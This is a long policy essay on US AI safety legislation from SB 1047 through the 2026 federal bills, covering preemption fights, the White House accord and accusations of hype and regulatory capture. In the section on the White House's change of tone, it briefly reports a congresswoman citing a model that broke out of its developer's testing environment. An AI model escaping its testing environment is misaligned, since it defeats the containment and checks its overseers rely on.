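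Lengerich made a better version of the complaint, telling Bloomberg Law that people normally swear to things that have already happened, whereas this rule would have made them swear to their view of the future risks of a general-purpose technology. a16z added that nervous lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates useless to the state. Both points are reasonable. A prosecutor would have found it very hard to prove that an officer didn't believe the forecast they had sworn to, so the clause posed little threat to honest officers and probably wouldn't have caught many dishonest ones.

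Wiener removed the clause in August. It had mattered little to the bill's supporters, but opponents had based their most frightening argument on it for months.

### Liability

Both sides overstated their case on liability. a16z said the bill created new civil liability, and Wiener said this was false for startups. Wiener was right that the bill did not cover startups and that injured people could already sue any developer under ordinary law. But the liability was new for large developers. Existing law did not require them to publish a protocol or hire an auditor, and it did not let the attorney general fine them a tenth of a model's computing cost.

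Wiener also told the two firms that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties "and if a catastrophe then occurs". But the text at the time allowed civil penalties for any violation, which is why Anthropic asked Wiener to limit them. The final text limited them but still let the attorney general seek an injunction before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic thought this power remained open to abuse.

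It is less obvious that enforcement before harm was a defect. For most products, a legislature can let people sue after an accident and rely on the threat of damages to keep companies careful. That threat is weaker than it should be when a company could contribute to a catastrophe, because it may then owe far more than it owns, which is a good reason to let a state act early. Opponents worried that nobody yet knew what good precautions looked like, so a court might order the wrong ones. The standard in the final text, "reasonable care", is at least one that judges have long applied to other dangers.

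### Evidence and federal authority

By late August, opponents mainly argued that Congress, rather than California, should regulate advanced AI. OpenAI called for a "clear federal framework", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener answered that the company had not criticized any provision of the bill.

The case for federal rules is strong in principle, because AI models are used across state lines, weapons are a matter of national security, and companies would rather follow one law than fifty. The bill made some allowance for this by requiring developers to consider guidance from federal standards bodies and by exempting them from duties that strictly conflicted with a federal contract.

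But no federal law was on the way. Wiener (2024), replying to Lofgren on August 11, pointed out that Congress had failed for years to pass laws on data privacy or net neutrality. Anthropic also doubted that Congress would act in time. Both were right about at least the next two years. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes federal measures that were still a discussion draft in June 2026 and a newly introduced bill in July.

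*SB 1047 final takes and also AB 3211*, a blog post from the last weeks of the fight over the bill, proposed testing OpenAI by asking whether it would support an identically worded federal law. In 2023, Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for something stricter, a licensing system for powerful models. When Congress is doing nothing, asking for federal rules has the same practical effect as asking for none, even if a company sincerely wants one national license and no state laws.

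a16z also made two constitutional arguments that pull against each other. It claimed that the bill placed an unlawful burden on commerce between states, and that developers could escape the bill by moving out of California. Wiener's reply was that the law would apply to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was based. Those words do not appear in the definition of a developer, so a16z had found a real gap. A court would have had to settle how far the law reached.

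Lofgren and Eshoo made the strongest case against acting now. They argued that the tests the bill relied on were immature, that researchers disagreed even about definitions, and that the evidence did not yet justify such a restrictive law. In support, they cited testimony to Congress by Emily Bender, one of the AI-ethics critics who had responded to the pause letter, although Bender had called for more regulation of AI companies.

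An earlier letter from House Democrats said that developers would have to follow federal testing guidance that did not exist. *Setting the Record Straight*, a rebuttal by the bill's supporters, partly answered this objection by noting that the bill only asked developers to consider such guidance and that the federal standards agency had published some in July. That guidance was only a draft, however, and the science was as immature as Lofgren and Eshoo thought. The bill dealt with this by letting each company design its own tests and then holding it to them, which may be about as much as a law can do at such a stage.

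The two also listed parts of the bill they liked: public reporting, whistleblower protections, and a public computing cluster for researchers. Most of what California enacted a year later came from that list.

### The veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on August 28 with 48 votes in favor, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and the Senate agreed to the amended version the next day. Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29.

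In the veto message, Newsom rejected two of the opponents' arguments. He disagreed with the claim that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He also agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe.

Governor Gavin Newsom objected that California's SB 1047 regulated models by size. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored how a model was used and applied the same standards to a large system whether it was doing something trivial or making critical decisions.

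The point about small models is true, but it is an argument for a broader law, which would have been worse for the startups that opponents said they were protecting. The point about use makes sense for discrimination or medical errors, where the harm depends on the setting. It makes less sense for bioweapons, because a model that can help somebody build one is dangerous even if most customers use it for harmless tasks.

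Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for being too narrow, but exactly one year later he signed SB 53, which is narrower. Both bills start at 10^26 operations of training compute, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The lobbying may have worked, and Newsom's veto message may have been cover, but the documents can't show either. Newsom had heard from Pelosi and eight House Democrats as well as from companies, and he signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before the veto. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), a study of comments on federal AI rules, repeats a warning from earlier research that a decision matching what one group wanted does not establish that the group captured the decision-maker.

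### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom enlisted several experts to help the state write rules for AI. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Their report recommended transparency, and Wiener built SB 53 around it.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish reports on new models, report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The law has no audit requirement, no shutdown rule and no ban on releasing dangerous models. Legislators narrowed the bill further before passing it. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, and let companies withhold from the public their risk assessments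 of models used only internally. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum fine for a violation is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way, but after the legislature had passed it. The version passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York governors often negotiate changes to a bill before signing it, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed this one in December 2025 on terms that removed the bar, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought much of the text into line with SB 53. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's. Alex Bores, who co-wrote the bill, later became a target of the industry's election spending.

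Audit requirements returned in Illinois with SB 315, which became law in July 2026. Kalkar and colleagues report that it requires large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit of catastrophic risks from 2028. California returned to the subject that September with SB 813, which sets up a state process for approving outside evaluators but does not require developers to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut has started a pilot program for evaluators, and Virginia is studying the idea.

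By then the largest laboratories had less reason to fight outside checks, at least when they could set the terms. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. Kalkar and colleagues are wary of this arrangement because the companies would still control much of what evaluators see, and disputes over publishing results had already begun.

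### Where each company stood

The positions below come from letters, committee records and public statements. CCIA is the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta.

| Company or group | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Offered support if amended, then said the benefits likely outweighed the costs | Endorsed it before passage |
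| OpenAI | Opposed, and asked for federal rules | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements; welcomed the signed law |
| Google | Opposed | CCIA opposed it unless amended |
| Meta | Opposed, including after passage | CCIA opposed it unless amended; Meta called the signed law a positive step |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | Credited its treatment of startups but objected to a state regulating how companies develop AI |
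| California Chamber of Commerce | Strongly opposed, including after the amendments | Opposed unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed, and asked for a veto | Opposed |

Anthropic was the first large AI company to back SB 53, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic backs California AI safety bill after Newsom vetoed 1st attempt* (2025). Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it.

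No one in the table became more hostile between 2024 and 2025, and several became less so. Chamber of Progress alone did not change its position. The large developers had come to accept transparency rules, which mostly required them to publish what they said they were already doing. Investors conceded more on the details than on the principle that states should stay out of AI regulation.

### What lobbying disclosures show

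OpenAI, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz all had registered lobbyists working on SB 1047, as Ghaffary (2024) reported when the Assembly passed it. The public records do not show how much they spent.

In California, an organization that employs lobbyists files a quarterly report with its total spending and a list of the bills it lobbied on, but it does not have to divide the total among the bills. If a company reports spending $200,000 in a quarter and lists SB 1047 with nine bills on privacy, taxes and deepfakes, it could have spent almost any amount up to $200,000 on SB 1047. Federal reports have the same problem.

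Federal lobbying totals are a poor measure of lobbying on state safety bills. The number of organizations lobbying the federal government on AI nearly tripled in 2023, and OpenAI spent about $1.8 million on federal lobbying in 2024, the year California legislators debated SB 1047. None of that money went to lobbying legislators in Sacramento or Albany, and much of it was spent on lobbying about chips, copyright, energy or government contracts. The count of organizations also includes some that wanted stricter rules.

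Lobbying disclosures also miss a good deal of influence. A company can pay dues to a trade group that lobbies in the group's name, or set up a website and ask founders to sign a letter. Several of the most effective interventions against SB 1047 were letters from members of Congress, which nobody has to report as lobbying.

### What the opponents changed

Opponents killed one bill and weakened the next two. They did not stop California, New York or Illinois from regulating frontier developers.

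California enacted versions of SB 1047's milder rules, on published safety protocols and whistleblower protection, only a year after the bill failed. The delay was longer for audits, which SB 1047 would have required from January 2026. The first audits under Illinois law are due in 2028.

Lawmakers have not restored the stronger powers. Neither SB 53 nor the signed RAISE Act lets a state stop the release of a model because it is too dangerous, and the fines are small enough for a large company to ignore. Supporters of SB 1047 would be mostly right to say that the opposition removed the parts that mattered, though some of what opponents removed deserved to go, including the perjury clause and the badly worded shutdown rule.

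This record is evidence against the provocation account. SB 53 also addressed catastrophic risk and came from the same senator and two of the same sponsors as the earlier bill, but it met a much calmer response because it asked for less. If warnings about catastrophe were what angered companies, a milder bill with the same purpose should not have calmed them so much. However, SB 53 also had a less provocative backer, since the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the earlier bill's sponsor most closely tied to the extinction statement, did not sponsor it.

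Opposition to bills unrelated to extinction gives the postponement account some support. In his letter to Lofgren, Wiener listed nine other California AI bills, on subjects such as election deepfakes and automated decisions about people, and said that a number of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of them. He did not say which companies or how hard they fought, and he had an obvious interest in making them look unreasonable. But his claim fits the rest of the record, in which companies objected most to the rules that would have burdened them most.

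## The campaign to override state AI laws

By 2025 opponents of state AI bills had weakened several of them, but they had to fight each one separately. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). A single act of Congress could override all the state laws, so the opponents sought federal legislation.

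The campaign's backers wanted Congress to use its power of preemption. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can set a floor, which states may add to, or a ceiling, which they may not exceed. It can also forbid states to regulate a subject without passing any rules of its own, which leaves the subject unregulated. People who ask for "one national standard" usually mean a ceiling, but the first measure they put before Congress was a ban on state regulation with almost no federal standard to replace it.

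### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states and cities from regulating AI for ten years. Ted Cruz of Texas took up the idea in the Senate. The bill was moving under a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but is meant for taxes and spending, so Cruz's committee rewrote the ban as a condition on federal funding. The condition applied to $500 million in new broadband grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

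Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium a top priority, and the White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Opponents included state attorneys general, privacy groups and more than 260 state legislators. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, led a majority of Republican governors in a letter against the moratorium, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Parents whose children had died after online harms also appealed to Congress. One said the moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity".

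Cruz nearly saved the ban. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* describes his agreement with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to cut it to five years and exempt some state laws. IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports that Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, said the compromise did nothing for children or consumers and called it "Section 230 on steroids", referring to the law that shields websites from many lawsuits over what their users post. Blackburn then backed out and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the provision. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

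The moratorium had much more support among senators than the vote suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove it once its defeat was certain. Republicans held 53 seats and Democrats were united against the ban, so four Republican defections were enough to defeat it. Cruz maintained that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Senate strikes AI provision from GOP bill after uproar from the states*. He had an interest in believing this, but the seat count makes it plausible.

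AI safety groups also opposed the moratorium, but they were not solely responsible for its defeat. The Republicans who broke with their party talked about deepfake videos, jobs and states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Axios reported in *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) that some thought their own states had good AI laws, while others disliked the threat to popular internet grants. Tying the ban to those grants had helped fit it into a budget bill, but gave senators another reason to vote against it. The populist congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene mentioned federalism before celebrating that "humans are safe for now".

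The breadth of the ban also supports the postponement account. It would have overridden state laws on deepfakes, discrimination and chatbots for children, most of which had nothing to do with human extinction. SB 1047 may still have made companies more anxious to act. Its successors were moving through the California and New York legislatures that summer, and a general ban would have stopped them too.

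### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, tried to put a similar ban into the annual defense bill. Trump supported him on social media, warning that "overregulation by the States" threatened growth and would let China catch up. Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, called it a "poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that the ban had nothing to do with defense and reflected how much technology companies were spending on lobbying. Republican leaders left the ban out of the final bill.

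In 2025, supporters of the ban twice tried to attach it to large bills that Congress was likely to pass for other reasons. This would have spared them a separate debate, and it resembles the quiet politics in which Pepper Culpepper found business strongest. Both attempts failed after governors, parents and state officials drew attention to them.

Trump then acted without Congress. In an order of December 11, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he set several agencies to work against state AI laws:

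- The attorney general was to create a task force whose only job was to challenge such laws in court.
- The commerce secretary was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose some broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- Other agencies were to consider withholding grants from states that enforced such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure rule for AI models that would override state rules.
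- The Federal Trade Commission was to explain when a state law that makes a model alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices.
- Two White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress.

A president can tell federal agencies what to do, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. Every item on this list depends on a court, on Congress, or on powers that Congress has already given an agency. Two Supreme Court cases about pork show why a federal statute matters. In 2012 the Court struck down a California restriction on meat sales because a federal law on slaughterhouses contained a preemption clause. In 2023 it rejected the industry's challenge to another California law, which rested only on the argument that the state was burdening interstate commerce. Trump's task force had no AI statute with a preemption clause, so it would have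 had to rely heavily on weaker arguments like the one that failed in 2023.

The threat to withhold broadband grants could deter state AI laws even without a victory in court, because a legislator might drop a bill rather than risk losing the money. Illinois still enacted its audit law seven months later.

Trump's stated reasons were competition with foreign adversaries, the burden of 50 different regimes on startups, and "ideological bias". His one example was a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. He did not mention extinction or the state laws on catastrophic risk. But he told the commerce secretary to look for laws that breach the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information, and California's SB 53 consists largely of disclosure rules.

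The order also exempted child-safety laws from the bill that the advisers were to draft, perhaps because child-safety advocates had helped defeat the moratorium. The exemption did not prevent the task force from suing over those laws.

### State laws in exchange for federal audits

In 2026 supporters of preemption began to offer federal rules in return. On June 4 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as foreseeable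 risks of killing or injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage.

The audits went further than any state law. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), released by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, gave each large developer a year to hire a licensed outside auditor and required a new audit every six months after that. The auditors would have had access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have judged whether a company's safety plan was good enough and whether the company had followed it. State attorneys general could have sued for up to $1 million per day if a company refused to cooperate. However, the audit section would have expired after three years, leaving time for only four or five audits of each company.

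In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. Bullock objected that a company might not have to act on what its auditor found, but saw a much bigger problem in the number of state laws the draft would override.

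Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", along with some rules on training data and watermarks. Bullock expected courts to apply the draft to more laws than these. The draft defined development to include training, fine-tuning and pre-release testing. If a state forbids chatbots to discuss suicide methods with children, and a company can comply only by retraining its model, then a law about how people use the chatbot also regulates, in practice, how the developer trains it. Judges have often considered a law's practical effect when applying similar clauses, as they did in the slaughterhouse case. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly override parts of a Texas law against building AI that produces child sexual abuse material, and possibly many states' protections for children who use chatbots.

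AI safety groups were among the first to attack the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which favors AI safety rules, began running advertisements in Trahan's home state before she released it. ARI's president, Brad Carson, said the bill turned a floor into a "federal ceiling". The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed its preemption of state laws. The House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The White House, by contrast, was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios's *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

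Safety advocates were now opposing a bill that contained much of what they had asked for. Bullock believed most of them would have supported it, or at least stayed neutral, if it had clearly replaced only the three frontier safety laws.

In July the sponsors introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and narrowed its preemption after seven weeks of comments, according to Capitol Releases. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed it. In its statement *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI continued to object to the preemption and complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor by September 17.

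By then, Cruz was negotiating in the Senate over much stronger rules. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Cruz, the majority leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were discussing a bill that would legally require developers to design against catastrophic risks and let the federal government block unsafe models. The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. In 2025, Cruz had offered the states almost nothing in exchange for giving up their powers.

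On September 16 a coalition asked the Senate for mandatory federal standards that would leave states free to add their own. The Center for AI Safety's political arm and the Future of Life Institute signed the letter, published by ARI (2026), as did Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies. Many critics of the moratorium had talked about children and consumers, and now groups devoted to those causes were signing a warning about "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". Years of public talk about extinction had not made these groups, at least, too embarrassed to raise the subject.

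### The case for one national standard

The usual argument for a single standard is about the cost of compliance. A company that sells software nationwide has to follow every state's law, and learning fifty sets of definitions and deadlines is much harder for a ten-person startup than for Google. Another argument is about democracy. Developers seldom build a separate model for each state, so the strictest large state can end up setting the rules for everyone, including people who don't elect its legislature.

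The argument that differing state laws are costly to comply with is fairly strong for laws on hiring, lending or privacy, which can affect small firms, but weak for frontier safety laws. Only three states had frontier safety laws by July 2026, and Bullock found their transparency rules substantially identical. These laws are also aimed at large developers, so a typical startup doesn't have to comply with them.

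Bullock's better argument for federal rules is that states lack the capacity to enforce complicated ones. Illinois requires competent auditors but gives no agency explicit power to decide what competence means. Companies choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors may compete for business by being lenient. A federal agency could license auditors, set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke licenses. California has a similar problem with disclosure under SB 53. Elon Musk's company xAI complied by publishing a short and very general safety plan, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Bullock adds that if AI becomes a serious danger to national security, the federal government will have to respond, and it can't acquire the expertise to do so in a few days.

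Federal competence is a reason for Congress to act, but not for it to stop the states from acting. A federal floor would provide that expertise and let the states keep their powers. It would not provide the uniformity that companies want most, so the two sides have a substantive disagreement.

The best argument against a federal ceiling on state AI laws is that AI changes faster than Congress does. The moratorium would have lasted until 2035. Even a three-year freeze would block laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be greater and easier to see. The federal standard could also be weak. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic had supported state safety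 bills more than any other large developer. If its draft was that weak, states have reason to be careful about giving up their powers for a federal bill that companies help to write.

In a fair exchange, Congress would override a state rule only after putting a working federal rule on the same subject in place. The moratorium did not meet that standard at all. The June draft came close to meeting it on frontier safety, but it also endangered state laws on other subjects without offering a substitute.

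### The White House changes its tone

In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Bullock writes that for more than a year afterward, the administration dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks and dealt with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws.

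The Trump administration had promised AI companies freedom from "cumbersome regulation," but its approach changed in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. In early June Trump signed an order for voluntary tests of such abilities before release, led by the National Security Agency. Officials talked about balancing innovation with safety and considered a licensing system like the one for new drugs. On June 12 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the model from the public, although no AI law authorized the administration to force it off the market.

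On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". They promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

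The companies agreed that by the end of December each would form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each was to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Bullock's worry about auditors who depend on their customers applies more strongly here than in Illinois, where the law will require audits.

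Officials changed their views on the danger of AI more than their views on regulation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that at the accord's announcement, Vance still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had not publicly changed his view by July.

The shift was most likely a response to what AI systems did. Bullock dates it to Mythos, and Basu describes the accord as a response to an alarming run of safety failures. Members of Congress gave similar reasons. Trahan said Mythos had persuaded her to support a federal bill, and Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's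 office). The administration's first measures also fit this explanation, because they dealt with hacking, which Mythos was good at, and left out most of what safety advocates had requested.

Other motives are possible. Trump announced the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, and a voluntary agreement can reduce the pressure for a binding one. Advocates may also have had an indirect influence, since they had promoted outside audits for years and officials could use the idea when they needed something quickly.

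### The bills of December 2026

By early December Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it, and none would override stronger state laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. All three bills would create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would require the least of companies and contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others, and let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would take effect after 18 months.

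The bills may lack preemption clauses largely because of who wrote them. Obernolte, who wanted preemption most, is not a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but they would still need the signature of a president who has repeatedly asked for a single federal standard.

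## The charges of hype, capture and hidden funding

Opponents of safety rules have also attacked the motives of the people who ask for them. They claim that AI companies warn of extinction to advertise their products, that large companies want safety rules to shut out competitors, and that a few rich donors have manufactured the concern. People often treat these accusations as one, but they imply different things. A company that wanted protection from competitors would need the rules to pass, whereas one that only wanted publicity would prefer its warnings to lead to no rules.

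Proving that someone has a bad motive for warning about AI would not show whether the danger is real. A company that sells burglar alarms benefits from news about burglaries and may exaggerate them, but people can check crime records to learn how common burglary is. Motives still matter, because most people can't assess AI risk themselves and have to decide whom to trust. They have reason to discount a warning from somebody who profits from it, and to check whether people who don't profit give the same warning.

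### Warnings as advertising

Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, made the advertising charge in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (2023), the week the pause letter made the news. His main point, which Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes, is that OpenAI need not worry about scaring off customers when it is selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". On this reasoning, a manager who believes that AI might end civilization will also believe that it can do routine work such as processing invoices, and will want it before competitors get it. Within three weeks, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Merchant for *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?* about the column and his forthcoming book on the Luddites.

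Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their two colleagues made a related charge in their reply to the pause letter. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of its recommendations, such as systems for telling real media from synthetic, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. This charge applies whatever the speaker's motives. If a language model only produces plausible text, a professor who sincerely warns that it may outthink humanity exaggerates its abilities just as a salesman would. An essay in Scientific American explains that people might make this mistake because the text sounds authoritative, so readers take it for reliable information. The four also wrote, in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, that the harms come from what people and corporations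 do with AI. Talk of powerful digital minds can distract from the people and corporations that deployed the systems.

The charge of exaggeration was stronger in 2023 than it is now. By 2026, Anthropic's Mythos could hack well enough to change the minds of officials who had spent a year dismissing such concerns.

Some evidence supports Merchant's charge about motives. In February 2019 OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released the full version that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay almost certainly brought the model more press than an ordinary release would have. Executives' choices about what to sign also fit the charge. Goudarzi (2023) reported that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis were among more than 350 people who signed the extinction statement.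 The statement committed them to nothing. Neither signed the pause letter, whose proposed pause would have interrupted their companies' most valuable work. But an executive who sincerely feared AI might also have refused to sign, expecting competitors to carry on.

The writer and computer scientist Cal Newport recently made a version of the charge in *Dear AI Companies*, accusing Anthropic of "doom trolling" for publishing a report about AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. He compares this to the Ford Motor Company announcing that its trucks might burst into flames. The comparison is good, but it partly undermines his charge. Ford would never advertise that way, because people don't buy trucks that catch fire. Unless AI buyers react very differently to such warnings, Anthropic had some reason besides sales to publish the report.

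Some of the warnings have come from people with nothing to sell, which would seldom happen if they were mainly advertising. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger, and he later cited this as a fact that the theory of a corporate conspiracy could not explain. The warnings also began before there was a product to advertise. Nick Bostrom's book came out eight years before ChatGPT, and Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's founding, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Altman was not selling a chatbot then, though he may already have had a use for the fear, since it later helped OpenAI recruit researchers and donors.

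A company that issued warnings only to attract customers would also have good reason to stop when those warnings cost it money. A Financial Times column that The Irish Times (2024) reprinted suggested that people would wait more patiently for useful AI products "if we hadn't been told repeatedly it could kill us all". In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, weeks after the company had publicized how well its models could hack.

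The pause letter is an especially poor example of advertising for OpenAI. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, accused its signatories of nearly the opposite, because a ban on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would freeze OpenAI's best product in place while other companies, including several that employed signatories, caught up. Elon Musk, who signed, had registered a competing company that month. His foundation had given the Future of Life Institute (FLI) about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other donor the institute listed, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Margaret Mitchell, one of Bender's co-authors, told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI". Musk plainly had a conflict of interest, but most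 of the other 31,000 signatories had no AI company to protect, and they are unlikely to have meant both to promote OpenAI and to hold it back.

The advertising charge is therefore a fair reason to be suspicious of company announcements, but it does not explain the safety movement well. Ethics critics made the charge within days of the first big public appeal, as the provocation account predicts, but they wanted more regulation of AI companies and did not organize to defeat safety rules.

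### Licenses and competitors

Much of the force of the capture charge comes from Altman's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on May 16, 2023. He asked for a new federal agency that would license the development of AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits. Later that month, Microsoft proposed licenses for the most capable models.

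Economists have long distrusted such requests. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites George Stigler's 1971 conclusion that an industry generally acquires regulation and designs it for its own benefit. Dickinson argues that laws written for a new technology tend to entrench incumbents, because a few large companies gain a lot from shaping the details while the cost is spread thinly over everyone else.

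Whether a licensing law protects large companies from competition depends more on its exemptions than on its sponsor's motives. Suppose a license costs $5 million a year in staff, tests and legal fees. That is half the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million, but 0.05 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion. If the license drives enough startups out of business, the large company gains more from their customers than it spends on compliance. But if the law exempts every company with less than $500 million in revenue, the startup pays nothing and the law doesn't protect the large company from competing with it.

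At the same hearing, Altman asked for exemptions, telling senators that a new law should not stop innovation by "smaller companies, open source models" and researchers working at a smaller scale. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, treats this as an appeal to the American dream, and notes that the largest technology companies buy startups or hire away their founders. That may be so, but someone who wants regulation to keep out small competitors doesn't usually ask legislators to exempt them. A threshold based on capability could still have applied to startups later, as training became cheaper.

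Critics mostly ignored the exemptions. In September 2023 the venture capitalist Bill Gurley gave a widely watched talk on regulatory capture, with examples from telecommunications and medical records, and credited Silicon Valley's success to its distance from Washington. In October, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were creating fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of trying to capture the regulation of AI. He told Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute that their warnings gave ammunition to the lobbyists, the same argument Marc Andreessen made about Baptists and bootleggers.

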